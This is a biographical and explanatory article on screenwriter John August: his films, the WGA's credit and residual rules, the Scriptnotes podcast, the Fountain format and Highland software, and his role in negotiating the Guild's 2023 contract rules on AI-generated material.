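# John August: screenwriter, Scriptnotes host and Writers Guild negotiator

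## The screenwriting career: Go, Big Fish and the films with Tim Burton

John August, born in Boulder, Colorado, in 1970, is an American screenwriter, director and novelist. He wrote the crime comedy Go (1999), wrote or co-wrote several films for the director Tim Burton, beginning with Big Fish (2003), and co-wrote Disney's live-action Aladdin (2019). He also co-hosts Scriptnotes, a weekly podcast about screenwriting, and runs a company that makes software for screenwriters. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) consists of two allied unions, West and East, that represent US film and television writers. August belongs to the West and has bargained with the studios on the WGA's behalf.

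### How studios hire, credit and pay screenwriters

A studio usually hires a screenwriter in steps, paying separately for a treatment (a prose outline of the film), a first draft and a second draft. The script is normally a work made for hire, so the studio owns the copyright and can shelve the script or hire someone else to rewrite it. In /Film's *John August On Why Writers Get Residuals*, August describes a trade in which the writer gives up a "bundle of authorship rights" for an upfront fee and later royalties, called residuals. A friend of August's likes to ask why nobody pays him residuals on the spreadsheets he made in 2003. *Residuals for Screenwriters*, from August's software company, Quote-Unquote Apps, begins its answer with the example of a Nashville songwriter, who earns money from a hit for as long as people buy it and radio stations play it.

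The WGA negotiates minimums for writers' fees and residuals with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), also sets the rules for screen credit. Residuals are payments to a credited writer when a film or programme is reused, for example on streaming. Under the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), a studio cannot make payment depend on whether it likes the draft.

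The credit a writer can get depends partly on two terms in the MBA, "source material" and "literary material", and Big Fish has an example of each. Daniel Wallace's novel is source material, an existing work on which a script is based. August's screenplay is literary material, which is anything a writer writes under the contract, whether an outline, a treatment or a full script. August read the novel before publication, but that is unlikely to have changed its status, because the definition in WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual* covers work from outside the Guild's jurisdiction as well as published work. The Guild later used the same two terms in its proposal on AI.

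The label affects credit first. "Written by" combines the story and screenplay credits. Under the WGA's *Appendix A*, a chart of the credit rules, a writer who adapts a novel can't get a story credit, and so can't get "Written by" either. This fits August's credits, which are "Written by" on Go and "Screenplay by" on Big Fish. An adapter also has less protection against later writers, because a second writer can share the credit by contributing more than 33 per cent of the final screenplay, compared with half on an original script. These are today's rules, and the details may have differed in 2003.

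For a film that costs $5 million or more, the current minimum for an original screenplay with treatment is $173,215, against $150,139 for an adaptation. The difference is within a dollar of the extra payment the schedule lists for a story. Residuals, however, can favour the adapter. According to the WGA's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025), the "Screenplay by" writer takes 75 per cent of the writers' residual if someone else has a story credit, and all of it if nobody does. A sole adapter like August on Big Fish would therefore collect the full amount. The novelist's credit is not among those listed as earning residuals, so a novelist has to rely on the sale of the film rights.

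August has worked through a harder case, Charlie's Angels: Full Throttle (2003). His sole story credit was worth 25 per cent. He split the screenplay credit, worth the other 75 per cent, equally with a writing team, the Wibberleys, so his total share was 62.5 per cent.

Writers earn no residuals from a film's cinema release. Afterwards they usually receive 1.2 per cent of what the company is paid for licensing the film to television or a streaming service, so a $2.5 million licence produces $30,000. The sums vary widely. August reported in 2007 that one second of the first Charlie's Angels in an iPhone advertisement had earned him $86.50. *Residuals and the Mystery of SVOD* (August, 2021) reports that Aladdin paid its two credited writers $331,086 between them in the third quarter of 2020, including $222,496 from streaming and online rental. August also saw a weakness in the formula when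 Disney's studio licenses Aladdin to Disney's own streaming service, because the fee is then "really just numbers on a spreadsheet". The MBA requires the company to estimate a fair fee from comparable films.

Credit also raises a writer's price. Citing a Guild review of more than a thousand feature contracts, August gave the median guaranteed payment as $140,000 for a writer with no credits and $400,000 for a writer with one. (A chart caption in the same post has $100,000 and $140,000, but only the larger pair fits his remark that one credit more than doubled a writer's pay.)

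### Training and Go (1999)

August earned a journalism degree at Drake University in Iowa. A summer film course at Stanford turned him towards screenwriting, and he went on to the Peter Stark Producing Program, a master's course for film producers at the University of Southern California. There he wrote Here and Now, a romantic tragedy. Nobody bought the script, but it got him an agent.

The agent got him work as a script doctor, a writer who repairs other people's scripts, which typecast him. By his own account, producers considered him only for films about gnomes, elves, dwarves and Christmas. He escaped this typecasting with Go, which he wrote on spec (without a commission). He wanted a script that a studio could sell as an action film, a thriller or a black comedy, so that readers would see his range.

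Go began as a short film called X, about a supermarket clerk named Ronna who tries to pull off a small drug deal to pay her rent. August based the setting on a grocery store on Sunset Boulevard. Friends who read the short asked what Simon, Ronna's absent co-worker, was doing in Las Vegas, and what was going on with Adam and Zack, the two actors who wanted the drugs. August wrote two more parts to answer those questions.

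The finished film runs through one night three times. Ronna's part ends when a car hits her outside a rave and drives off. The story then returns to the supermarket and follows Simon, whose trip to Las Vegas ends in a shooting and a car chase. It goes back again to follow Adam and Zack, whom a police detective has pressed into a sting operation, and reveals that they were in the car that hit Ronna. The last scenes, set the next morning, bring the survivors together. The later parts show the causes of events the audience has already seen, so the third can hold attention even though it is the quietest. Reviewers compared the structure with Pulp Fiction (1994). August has said that the comparison helped to get Go made and then made it easy to dismiss.

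Banner Entertainment planned Go as a $3.5 million independent production, with August as a co-producer who would be on set every day. Shortly before the shoot, the foreign financing collapsed because the cast had no bankable white male star, and Columbia Pictures stepped in. August also directed the second unit, the smaller crew that shoots additional material. These roles gave him far more say than a screenwriter normally has. In an interview with Pingel for a Charlie's Angels website, he attributed this to the budget, saying that at $5 million nobody was going to panic over a risky choice of tone or plot. He said the first Charlie's Angels, unlike Go, was made by committee, with every decision open to second-guessing.

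Go grossed $28.5 million worldwide. That is a clear success against August's budget figure of $5 million, but less clear against another published figure of $20 million, because cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales. Critics mostly liked the film. The more important result for August was a sole "Written by" credit on a studio release.

### Big Fish (2003)

While Go was still in post-production, August read Wallace's novel Big Fish in manuscript, about six months before its publication. He persuaded Columbia to acquire the film rights in September 1998 so that he could adapt it, and the film came out five years later.

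The book is a set of tall tales about Edward Bloom, a travelling salesman from Alabama. August's main decision was to use more than one narrator. In the film, Edward's son Will, who no longer believes any of the stories, comes home because his father is dying and tries to find out what really happened. Edward's versions play as flashbacks, with a giant, a witch and a circus ringmaster who is also a werewolf. Near the end, a stroke leaves Edward barely able to speak, and he asks Will to tell him how he dies. Will reconciles with his father by taking over as narrator and making up a tall tale of his own, which gives the loosely connected episodes an ending to build towards. Under the Guild's credit rules, this kind of work counts as writing, and arbiters are to give weight to an adapter's original choice and arrangement of source material.

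In August 2000 the producers, Bruce Cohen and Dan Jinks, began talks with Steven Spielberg about directing Big Fish. Spielberg wanted Jack Nicholson to play the older Edward and asked August for new sequences to give Nicholson more to do. Spielberg then left to make Catch Me If You Can, and later admitted that asking for the changes had been a mistake. August and the producers went back to the earlier version, and August added the best material from the other drafts. Burton, whose own father had died not long before, signed on in April 2002.

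Big Fish cost $70 million and grossed $123.2 million worldwide. Reviews were mostly favourable, but Roger Ebert thought that Will had a point and that Edward was a blowhard. That reaction is a risk for a film that needs the audience to side with Edward in the end. August received a BAFTA nomination for best adapted screenplay, one of seven for the film.

### Charlie and the Chocolate Factory (2005)

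Warner Bros. had spent years trying to make a second film of Roald Dahl's 1964 novel *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Dahl's widow and daughter had artistic control, including approval of the writers. Scott Frank completed two drafts and left in 2001, Gwyn Lurie started over in 2002, and Pamela Pettler rewrote Lurie's script. In December 2003 Burton hired August to start again from the book.

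August had written Dahl a fan letter as a child but had never seen the 1971 film. He asked Burton whether he should watch it, and Burton said no. August went through the novel with a highlighter, saving even small pieces of Dahl's description, and finished the script in three and a half weeks.

He has sole screenplay credit. Under the present rules, starting from scratch would not have been enough to secure it, because Guild arbiters must presume that a later writer had access to the earlier scripts if the drafts are significantly similar, and the writer cannot rebut that presumption. If credit required a contribution of more than a third in 2005, as it does now, none of the three earlier writers established one.

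Burton and August restored much from Dahl's novel that the 1971 film had left out, including the Indian prince's chocolate palace, Charlie's father, and the squirrels that attack Veruca Salt. Their largest addition was a childhood for Willy Wonka, shown in flashbacks, in which he runs away from his father, Wilbur, a dentist who forbids him sweets. They changed the ending to fit this backstory. Wonka offers Charlie the factory only if he leaves his family behind, a condition not in the novel, and Charlie refuses. Wonka's business declines until Charlie helps him make peace with Wilbur, and then the whole Bucket family moves into the factory.

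Burton wanted Wonka to have a father because he thought the character would otherwise be "just a weird guy". The addition also solves a structural problem, since someone in a two-hour film has to change and Charlie is good from start to finish. But explaining Wonka makes him less mysterious. The Dahl estate had doubts about Wilbur, the father, but backed Burton. The studio had wanted to remove Mr Bucket, make Charlie cleverer and present Wonka as an ideal father figure.

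August also wrote the lyrics for "Wonka's Welcome Song", which brought him a Grammy nomination in 2006. Charlie and the Chocolate Factory cost $150 million and, by August's figures, took $475 million worldwide. He has published its residuals for the 15 months after its cinema run, which included $789,439 from home video and $272,283 from pay television. He lists the total as $837,146, but those two amounts add up to $1,061,722, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Aladdin generated $1,388,299 in residuals over the equivalent period, more than half of it from streaming and rentals, a category that generated nothing for Charlie.

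### Corpse Bride (2005)

Burton made Corpse Bride, a stop-motion musical, at the same time as Charlie. It is based on a Jewish folktale about a young man who practises his wedding vows in a wood and finds that he has married a dead woman. August shares the screenplay credit with Caroline Thompson and with Pettler, whose work on Charlie he had replaced.

The credit does not show how much of the script August wrote. On a live-action film under the Guild's Minimum Basic Agreement, three writers can share a screenplay credit only in unusual cases and after arbitration. Three anonymous Guild members read the drafts without knowing who wrote them. Animation mostly falls outside those rules, and the Guild negotiates terms for animated projects separately. In 2013 August drew a flowchart showing that a writer who would receive residual cheques for a live-action film would usually receive none if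 the same script were animated. The Animation Guild, a different union, objected that its members do get residuals, in the form of payments into their health plan. August replied that by residuals, screenwriters mean money they can pay the rent with.

August wrote the lyrics to "According to Plan", "Remains of the Day" and "Tears to Shed" for Corpse Bride, with music by Danny Elfman. The songs tell part of the story. "According to Plan" explains that one family wants the marriage for rank and the other for money. "Remains of the Day" tells how the title character's fiancé robbed and murdered her on the night they were to elope. The film grossed $118.1 million on a $40 million budget and received an Academy Award nomination for best animated feature.

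### The rest of the record

August's other credits are more mixed, and the television work has been the least successful part.

| Year | Work | August's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | God (short film) | Writer, director | Early showcase for the actor Melissa McCarthy |
| 2000 | D.C. (television series) | Creator, co-executive producer | Seven episodes made, four aired |
| 2000 | Titan A.E. | Co-writer | Animated science fiction feature |
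| 2000 | Charlie's Angels | Co-writer | Led to a sequel |
| 2003 | Charlie's Angels: Full Throttle | Story; co-writer of screenplay | Golden Raspberry nomination for worst screenplay |
| 2003 | Alaska (television film) | Writer, executive producer | One-off television film |
| 2007 | The Nines | Writer, director | Premiered at Sundance; his only feature as director |
| 2010 | Prince of Persia: The Sands of Time | Executive producer | Helped to pitch the game adaptation |
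| 2012 | Dark Shadows | Story only | Burton film |
| 2012 | Frankenweenie | Screenwriter | Burton's stop-motion remake of his own 1984 short |
| 2013 | Big Fish (stage musical) | Writer | Opened in Chicago, then Broadway |
| 2018–2020 | Arlo Finch (three novels) | Author | Adventure series for children of about 8 to 12 |
| 2019 | Aladdin | Co-writer, with Guy Ritchie | $1.05 billion worldwide |

August told Pingel that he wished Full Throttle had been more "girl-centered", that it had tried too hard to please teenage boys, and that the sexuality went too far for his taste. He had the sole story credit but could not control the film's tone, which is normal for a writer whose employer owns the script. He did get a second chance at Big Fish, which he adapted for the stage with the songwriter Andrew Lippa and the director Susan Stroman.

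In 2016 the Writers Guild of America West gave August its Valentine Davies Award, which honours service to the industry and the wider community. Aladdin is his most recent feature credit. Studios pay for many scripts that they never film, so a list of credits leaves out much of a working screenwriter's output. August's blog has categories for Shazam, Tarzan, Preacher and Monsterpocalypse, none of which led to a screen credit for him, and another called Dead Projects, which contains 18 posts.

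## The blog, the Scriptnotes podcast and the screenwriting software

### johnaugust.com

The posts on unmade films are a small part of johnaugust.com. August set up the blog in 2003 to hold the hundred or more advice columns he had written for IMDb. *About* gives the total as more than 1,500 posts. Most of the site is a question-and-answer section on screenwriting. Its largest category, on the film industry, has 489 posts, while the wording of scripts has 238 and rights and copyright has 96. A sister site, screenwriting.io, gives short answers to basic questions. The blog also has a library of August's own scripts, so readers can check his advice against them.

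August writes bluntly on his blog about work that went badly, and calls making his television series D.C. "a terrible experience". The blog also has 162 posts about the WGA.

### Scriptnotes

In June 2011 August emailed another screenwriter, Craig Mazin, to suggest a podcast. Mazin, who later created the television series Chernobyl, had been writing a blog, The Artful Writer, and liked the idea of talking about screenwriting without having to write about it. August posted the "inaugural episode" of Scriptnotes on 30 August 2011, calling it something the two of them were trying out, though some biographies give 2012 as the podcast's first year. Scriptnotes reached episode 763 on 1 December 2026, just under 800 weeks after the first episode, so the hosts have seldom missed a week. Repeats fill some of the gaps.

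In *Scriptnotes Ep. 1* (August, 2011), Mazin named craft, the business, the union and psychology as possible subjects for the podcast. Half of the episode was about the coming WGA elections and what the Guild's board does. The other half was about "pitching a take", which means telling a studio or producer how you would write a project they already have in mind. The hosts' questions were mostly practical, such as what each side expects from the meeting, how much work the writer should do beforehand, and how pitching a take differs from pitching an original idea.

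Episodes run from about half an hour to two hours. The hosts usually discuss a topic or interview a guest, answer listeners' questions, and each recommend "One Cool Thing". Paying subscribers get a bonus segment and the back catalogue. The latest 20 episodes are free, as are transcripts of the whole run. Guests in the autumn of 2026 included Aaron Sorkin and the Pixar director Andrew Stanton. For Sorkin's visit, August brought some of Sorkin's scenes as a case study in writing conflict.

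The Three Page Challenge, which began in 2012, is the segment closest to a class. Listeners send in three pages of a script, almost always the opening three. The show's producer usually picks three entries per episode and posts them online so that the audience can read them first. The hosts then go through the pages and give their opinion. In August 2026 Lucia Aniello and Paul W. Downs, two of the creators of the comedy series Hacks, sat in as guest readers. The segment teaches writers how to set a scene, introduce a character and format a script much better than it teaches plotting, because three pages are too few to show whether a plot works.

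"How Would This Be a Movie?", which started in 2015, deals with the work done before anyone has written a page. The hosts take several stories from the news and discuss which genre would suit each one, what a film would have to leave out or expand, and whether there is a film in it at all. Listeners hear two professionals work up a take, the task the hosts described in episode one. The first edition covered corruption at FIFA, the Large Hadron Collider and sexual assault on college campuses. An edition in August 2026 used crime stories.

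August also teaches by reframing questions. Beginners commonly worry about how to get an agent. For an early episode, August changed the question to how to get the right agent or manager to notice you, which puts more emphasis on having a script worth noticing and less on getting access to representatives.

We know more about how loyal the show's listeners are than how many there are. August once read out the results of a listener survey on air: 82 per cent heard almost every episode, half had listened for five years or longer, and 40 per cent had found the show by word of mouth. Fans are the people most likely to fill in a survey, so these figures probably overstate listeners' loyalty. The show also reaches people inside the industry. The actor and director Elizabeth Banks called it her favourite podcast in 2016. That year the creators of Game of Thrones explained in a live episode how they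 had reshot most of their first pilot after a bad screening for Mazin and other writers, and Vanity Fair reported the story.

### The book and the advice trade

In 2021, on the 500th episode, August described plans for a book that would present his conversations with Mazin in an "optimized version", along with interviews with past guests. Chris Csont, who edits August's newsletter, was to edit it. The book Crown published in 2025 is closer to a manual. According to Filmmaker Magazine's *John August on “Scriptnotes” (the Book)*, August, Mazin and their team combed the transcripts and arranged the material in 21 chapters, each with a section of advice from guests such as Christopher Nolan. Mazin alone wrote the longest chapter, "How to Write a Movie", and built it around Finding Nemo.

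One example in the book comes from Big Fish. In an earlier draft, Will told the mourners at the funeral the story of his father Edward's death. The producers asked August what would happen if Will told it to his father instead. August recalls that the change took a lot of work, but it gave Will a crisis to get through at the bedside. It also left the funeral free for the surprise that the people in Edward's stories were real. Asked whether the film could have stopped at Edward's death, August said no. Will's journey ends there, but the audience needs time to take it in, which is also why Star Wars ends with a medal ceremony. The example teaches well because the reader can see the problem, the change and its effect on the next scene.

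The magazine's interviewer, a professional script reader for a decade, recommended the book to all writers, especially new ones. But according to the same article, other books, classes and "overnight gurus" since Syd Field's manual Screenplay (1979) have promised beginners a breakthrough if they follow a set structure, and many of these businesses are predatory.

August complains that screenwriting books spend too long defining terms, which doesn't help a writer get through the day's work. He also rejects some of their rules, including one that limits a script to what the audience will see and hear. That rule forbids addressing the reader with phrases like "we see", which August thinks are fine because the writer is trying to recreate the experience of watching a film. His blog has a category called So-Called Experts, with 47 posts.

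August is in the advice business too. He sells a book, podcast subscriptions, an app and packs of cards for writers who are stuck. In two Scriptnotes episodes in the autumn of 2026, the hosts or a guest drew cards from a character kit that his company was about to release. August answers the charge that he is a guru by saying that he and Mazin disagree. August writes scenes in any order and assembles them later, while Mazin starts at page one and writes in order. August said that blogs, including his own, had felt "so authoritarian" by comparison. Advice is certainly harder to mistake for a law when two people each describe how they would do it. August still has a commercial interest, but a beginner can get most of the teaching for free from the transcripts and blog.

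August also concedes that he and Mazin, who both came out of feature films, have "a bit of a features bias". The "all is lost" moment, a low point late in the story, can work in a film comedy, but he thinks it is the wrong way to plan episodic television. He is more confident about films with several leads, citing Go as an example, and estimates that 90 per cent of the book applies to them.

### Fountain

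August's best-known contribution to screenwriting software is Fountain, a set of rules for typing a screenplay in plain text, which any computer or phone can read. Screenwriters mostly exchange scripts as PDFs or as files from Final Draft, the dominant screenwriting program. Final Draft files need software that can read the format. PDFs open anywhere but are awkward to edit, because they record where the words sit on the page and usually not which of them are dialogue. Other screenwriting programs could already export plain text, but according to the FAQ on Fountain's website, they dropped bold and italics, centred text and dual dialogue (two characters speaking at once) without warning the writer.

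Fountain keeps those things by marking them with ordinary punctuation. August had wanted something like it since 2004. In 2008 he and the programmer Nima Yousefi released Scrippets, a tool for showing bits of screenplay in blog posts. The filmmaker Stu Maschwitz was separately developing Screenplay Markdown, named after Markdown, John Gruber's system for formatting plain text. They combined the two projects as Fountain in 2012 and made it free for any developer to use. Here is a short invented scene:

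```
INT. SUPERMARKET - NIGHT

A clerk counts the money in her till, then counts it again.

CLERK
(to herself)
Eleven dollars short.

CUT TO:
```

The software identifies each line's type from its wording, its capitals and the blank lines around it, so the writer doesn't type any codes. The basic rules on Fountain's site fit in a few lines, and Quote-Unquote Apps' *Fountain Syntax* gives the details for scene headings.

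| Line | Element | How software recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| INT. SUPERMARKET - NIGHT | Scene heading | Starts with INT, EXT or similar; blank line before and after |
| A clerk counts the money... | Action | Fits none of the other rules |
| CLERK | Character | All capitals; blank line before, none after |
| (to herself) | Parenthetical | Parentheses, within a speech |
| Eleven dollars short. | Dialogue | Comes after a character's name or a parenthetical |
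| CUT TO: | Transition | Capitals ending in TO:, with a blank line on either side |

The rules sometimes misclassify a line. For example, the software would treat the scene heading "RIFLE SIGHT" as action because it doesn't start with INT or EXT. Typing a full stop in front forces the line to be a scene heading, and a greater-than sign forces a transition. August wrote that he and Maschwitz had tried to balance normal uses against odd cases and always expected to revise the rules. For version 1.1, they discussed more of these forcing marks and a way to mark song lyrics.

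Fountain's creators also meant it as an archive format. Even if every screenwriting program disappeared, a person could still read the file above.

### Highland and the other tools

August founded Quote-Unquote Apps in 2010. An early product let people read Final Draft files on an iPad. Weekend Read, released in 2014, is for reading scripts on a phone, and August uses it to publish a themed collection of screenplays each week. He also commissioned a typeface, Courier Prime, from the designer Alan Dague-Greene as a more readable alternative to Courier New. According to Quote-Unquote Apps, scripts still use 12-point Courier because every character has the same width, which keeps page lengths consistent enough to serve as a rough guide to running time.

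The company's main product, Highland, began in 2012 as a Mac utility for converting scripts between PDF, Final Draft and Fountain. It could "melt" a PDF into editable text. It also worked as a Fountain editor, and that side grew. With *Highland 2*, Quote-Unquote Apps extended the screenplay tools to novels, blog posts and school reports. *Introducing Highland Pro* (August, 2025) announced the current version for Mac, iPad and iPhone on 4 March 2025. It has a shelf for lines the writer has cut but may want back. Later updates added a view of the whole script at once and Fling, which sends readers a temporary web copy and brings their comments back into the draft.

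Highland gave August a commercial interest in screenwriting software, which he often discussed on the podcast. He and Mazin had criticised Final Draft on several episodes, and in early 2014 its chief executive, Marc Madnick, came on Scriptnotes to correct what he saw as misconceptions. The interview went badly for Madnick, and the hosts of a technology podcast who heard it concluded that Final Draft had neglected its code for years. Their view carries more weight than August's because his company already had a rival product.

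Highland Pro is sold by subscription, whereas Highland 2 was a one-time purchase. August (2026) reports in *What I learned from a year of Highland Pro* that about 60 per cent of people who tried it became paying customers, and that it earned more in its first year than Highland 2 had in the previous four combined. It is still a small business, with more than 45,000 downloads and 6,000 monthly users according to Quote-Unquote Apps' *One Year of Writing with Highland Pro*. August also lists mistakes, including paying Apple a 30 per cent commission instead of 15 for two months because the company had moved its apps to a new account. Reviews of the iPhone and iPad version are considerably worse than those of the Mac version.

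One App Store reviewer, a user since the first beta, argued that subscriptions push developers to keep adding features until a simple program becomes bloated. He would rather pay $50 every few years than $60 a year. Quote-Unquote Apps replied that subscriptions let it look after existing users instead of chasing new ones. The first year gives some support to both views, because the company added several large features and also rebuilt the unreliable syncing between devices. If a subscription lapses, Highland Pro still opens, prints and exports the writer's scripts, in keeping with the idea behind Fountain. But moving scripts between programs can be less smooth. Another reviewer found that apostrophes in a Final Draft script had turned into asterisks in Highland, and hesitated to recommend it to anyone whose collaborators use Final Draft.

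### AI in Highland Pro

Highland Pro can use generative AI, which produces text or images after training on existing work, through a feature called /lookup. According to Quote-Unquote Apps' *How lookup works*, the writer types a slash and a request on a new line, and the app marks the line in gold. The app carries out simple commands itself and sends other requests to the company's server. If the request begins with a keyword such as "define", "synonym" or "rhyme", the server looks up the answer in a database. Anything else may go to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, but only if the setting "Allow other lookups, including LLMs" is on.

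Quote-Unquote Apps says the server receives the gold words and an ID number, but never the script. It invites doubters to check this with software that monitors network traffic. The company also promises in its *Privacy Policy* not to keep the text of requests or answers. That promise covers the company's own records, but some requests go on to an outside service. In early 2025, the company estimated that an LLM answer used 1,000 to 2,000 joules of energy, which it compared to a Google search.

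Quote-Unquote Apps may add more AI to Highland Pro. It has said it will use Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system, to handle some requests on the device. Its *Highland Pro Roadmap* also lists natural-language answers to questions about how to use the app. Neither plan involves writing the script for the user.

Quote-Unquote Apps also designed /lookup not to write for its users. The company describes each request as a separate question to "a faceless encyclopedia", with answers limited to two sentences. Beta testers used it that way, but a few days after the public launch, a user asked it to write a scene, and it produced a short one "in the style of John August". The company called the scene terrible and was able to reproduce the result.

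## Guild service and the 2023 contract rules on AI

In 2023, August helped negotiate the Writers Guild of America's first contract rules on AI. He had belonged to the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW) since 1995, and from 2010 he sat on its Committee on the Professional Status of Writers, which spent years visiting studios to complain about free rewrites. When the WGAW gave him the Valentine Davies Award in 2016, it cited his help to other writers, including his podcast, Scriptnotes, which then had more than 40,000 listeners a week. It also cited his campaigning for same-sex marriage and his work on school buildings for a children's charity in Malawi.

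### The Guild's board, 2017–2019

Members elected August to the board of the WGA West in September 2017 for a two-year term. According to *WGAW 2017 Officers & Board Of Directors Election Results* (2017), he received 1,634 votes, the most of the eleven candidates. About three-quarters of the 2,142 ballots included his name.

In *I'm joining the WGA board*, August (2017) wrote that writers kept telling him nothing worked the way it used to. Television seasons were short, and studios were working out films in writers' rooms, where nobody was sure when the writing began or who should get credit for it. He worried that it might become almost impossible to make a living as a writer in Hollywood. He didn't mention AI. The new technology he had in mind was virtual reality, which he thought might even bring writers more work.

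Most of his work on the board was about everyday pay problems. In *My Non-Candidate Statement*, August (2019) says he co-chaired a new screenwriting subcommittee with Michele Mulroney, to whom he gives most of the credit. They surveyed members and chose to focus on free work, late payment and one-step deals, in which the studio commits to paying for only one draft. They then took these complaints to the heads of Paramount, Sony, Warner Bros., Universal and Disney. August also led work on the Start Button, a Guild tool that records when a writer begins a draft and when she hands it in, so that the Guild has evidence if a cheque is late or a producer keeps asking for unpaid changes.

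These complaints continued after his term. The Guild made progress on one-step deals in 2023, when the new contract guaranteed a second step to screenwriters paid no more than twice the minimum for a first draft.

August left the board in September 2019. He had decided not to run again because he was planning to direct a film. WGAW's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2019 Officers and Board Of Directors* (2019) does not list him.

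### The dispute with the talent agencies

The biggest fight of those years was with the writers' own agents. Large agencies collected "packaging fees" directly from the studios that employed their clients, and some had begun to produce films and television themselves. The Guild saw a conflict of interest, because an agency that has its own deal with a studio has less reason to push for higher writers' pay. In March 2019 members voted by 95.3 per cent to authorise a code of conduct that banned both practices. By the WGA's count, more than 7,000 members dismissed their agents the following month.

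August sat on the committee that negotiated with the agencies, and much of his public work was explaining the dispute. He devoted an episode of Scriptnotes to twenty questions about it, and he and Mulroney recorded WGA's *Agency Campaign Update* (2019) for screenwriters who suddenly had no agent. During the 2019 election, when candidates accused the Guild of refusing to negotiate, he wrote in reply that the Guild had never stopped negotiating. He added that committee members, himself included, had spent hours debating which compromises to accept from individual agencies.

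His opponents were partly right. In June the Guild had announced that it would no longer negotiate with the agencies' association, and at least one of the candidates August quoted wanted it to resume those negotiations. But the Guild's approach worked. The four largest agencies signed separately, the last of them in February 2021, and packaging of Guild-covered projects ended in June 2022.

In WGA's *Meet the Negotiating Committee*, a set of profiles from the 2023 talks, August says he has served on the negotiating committee four times. He was on the committee for the 2014 contract, and the WGA's lists for 2020 and 2023 include him. The other time was probably on the agency committee, since WGAE's *WGA Announces Negotiating Committee* (2016) does not list him for the 2017 contract. In 2020 the pandemic made a strike threat impossible, but the Guild still won paid family leave, and Chris Keyser,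 a co-chair of the 2023 committee, credits August with a central part in that.

### How AI reached the bargaining table

August's *My history with AI* (2023) gives the fullest account of where the AI proposal came from. It begins in August 2021, when a friend introduced him to Amit Gupta, who was starting a company called Sudowrite. Gupta described the product as "Photoshop for text". It was a web page with a text box and buttons that rewrote or expanded what the user entered. August found it primitive but close to magic. He also saw that if Sudowrite could do this, so could companies that would happily replace writers. His company made a small investment in Sudowrite, which listed him as an adviser.

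In June 2022 Stephen Follows, a data scientist who had worked with August before, invited him onto a podcast about an attempt to write a screenplay with AI. Follows and a friend showed August how they generated scenes with an early version of OpenAI's GPT. August thought the scenes fell short of first-year film school work, but he was alarmed that the pair were working with a producer who had signed the Guild's contract. That raised practical questions about who the writer of record would be, who would get credit, and whether anyone could copyright the script.

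August called Guild staff with these questions in early July. The board of the WGA West then set up a committee to study the subject, and the committee recommended a proposal. In November 2022 the negotiating committee considered adding it to the pattern of demands, the list of aims the Guild takes into bargaining. Some members wondered whether it was too early, since ChatGPT had only just appeared.

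August answered that the contract runs for three years and the technology was improving too fast to wait for the next one. Keyser explained another reason for haste on Scriptnotes, while discussing streaming. If the Guild leaves a provision alone for several contracts, the studios call it mature and resist reopening it. The Guild had already lost three years on streaming because of the pandemic, and it risked the same with AI if studios grew used to working without rules.

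August's stake in Sudowrite was a possible conflict of interest, because he was bargaining over AI writing while his company had money in a business that sold it. He described the investment in the same post, published on 19 May 2023, in the third week of the strike. He wrote that neither he nor his company "ever made a cent" from it and that his apps had never used Sudowrite's technology. Highland Pro's LLM lookups came later. He also wrote that "advisor" overstated his role, because he had neither promoted the product nor used it after the first few weeks.

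The post does not mention any complaints about the stake, or when August told the rest of the committee about it. Although he had earned nothing from it, he could still have had something to gain, because investors in a young company usually make their money when someone buys it. The better defence is that the proposed restrictions on AI writing were unlikely to help Sudowrite, which in any case aimed its product at prose fiction, a market the MBA does not cover.

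### The proposal

Under the proposal, as the WGA (2023) summarised it on the eve of the strike, AI could not write or rewrite literary material or be used as source material, and the companies could not use scripts covered by the MBA to train it. Training means running existing works through a model so that it can produce similar ones.

August's screenplay for Big Fish is "literary material," and the Wallace novel he adapted is "source material." Without the new rule, a studio could have a chatbot write a heist film, call the result source material, as if it were a novel, and hire a writer to "adapt" it. The studio could then pay her as an adapter, which at today's minimums would save it $23,076 on a film costing $5 million or more. Like any adapter, she would have no claim to a "Written by" credit and less protection against later writers. She could also lose her separated rights, which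 the MBA gives to the writer of an original story and which cover things like books and stage versions.

The studio could also treat the chatbot's work as a first draft and pay the writer only to rewrite it. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes this fear and notes that revision pays substantially less. In both cases the writer might have to replace nearly every line of a bad draft and still earn less than she would for writing the script from scratch.

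The ban on training dealt with what August and his colleagues sometimes called the "Nora Ephron Problem". A studio that owned Ephron's screenplays could feed them into an AI system and generate a "new" script in her voice. Rules about writers' fees would not help, because the studio might not need another writer.

### The studios' refusal

According to August, the studios said during negotiations that the technology was new and that they were "not inclined to limit their ability to use" it. He called this "ominous and unacceptable". He also wrote that they had refused to make a counter-offer, which isn't quite right, because the Guild's own summary lists an offer of annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. August evidently thought little of that offer, since he wrote that writers could not "spend three years stalling with committees".

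The AMPTP (2023) gave fuller reasons in a statement of 4 May. It said writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how the Guild determines credits. It argued that this was complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted, and so needed much more discussion. It added that the existing contract already defined a "writer" as a person, so AI-generated material could not receive a writing credit.

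Copyright was a real difficulty, which the final contract dealt with. The point about the definition of a writer didn't address the Guild's concern. If a chatbot isn't a writer under the MBA, its draft looks like work from outside the Guild's jurisdiction, and such work can count as source material. The AMPTP came close to admitting this in August, when it compared its new offer with the case of a studio buying a script from a British writer not working under the MBA. It said an American writer hired to base a screenplay on that script had less protection than she would have with an AI draft under the offer.

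### From strike to settlement

The strike began on 2 May 2023 and lasted 148 days. AI was one of many issues. When Keyser presented the Guild's demands to members, he opened with the shift to streaming and how it had devalued writing. The Guild estimated that its proposals were worth $429 million a year to writers and the studios' offer $86 million. The settlement came to $233 million.

The studios offered most of the final AI terms well before the strike ended, in a proposal that the AMPTP made on 11 August 2023 and published on 22 August. In another statement from the strike (AMPTP, 2023), the companies said that the two sides were close on AI and that the Guild had not responded when asked to identify any remaining holes. Comparing the August offer with the WGA's summary of the deal, dated 25 September 2023, shows what changed.

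| Issue | Guild's proposal, 1 May | Studios' offer, 11 August | Final contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text as literary material | No | No | No |
| AI text as source material | No | No | No |
| Telling writers that material came from AI | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Making a writer use AI to write | Not listed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
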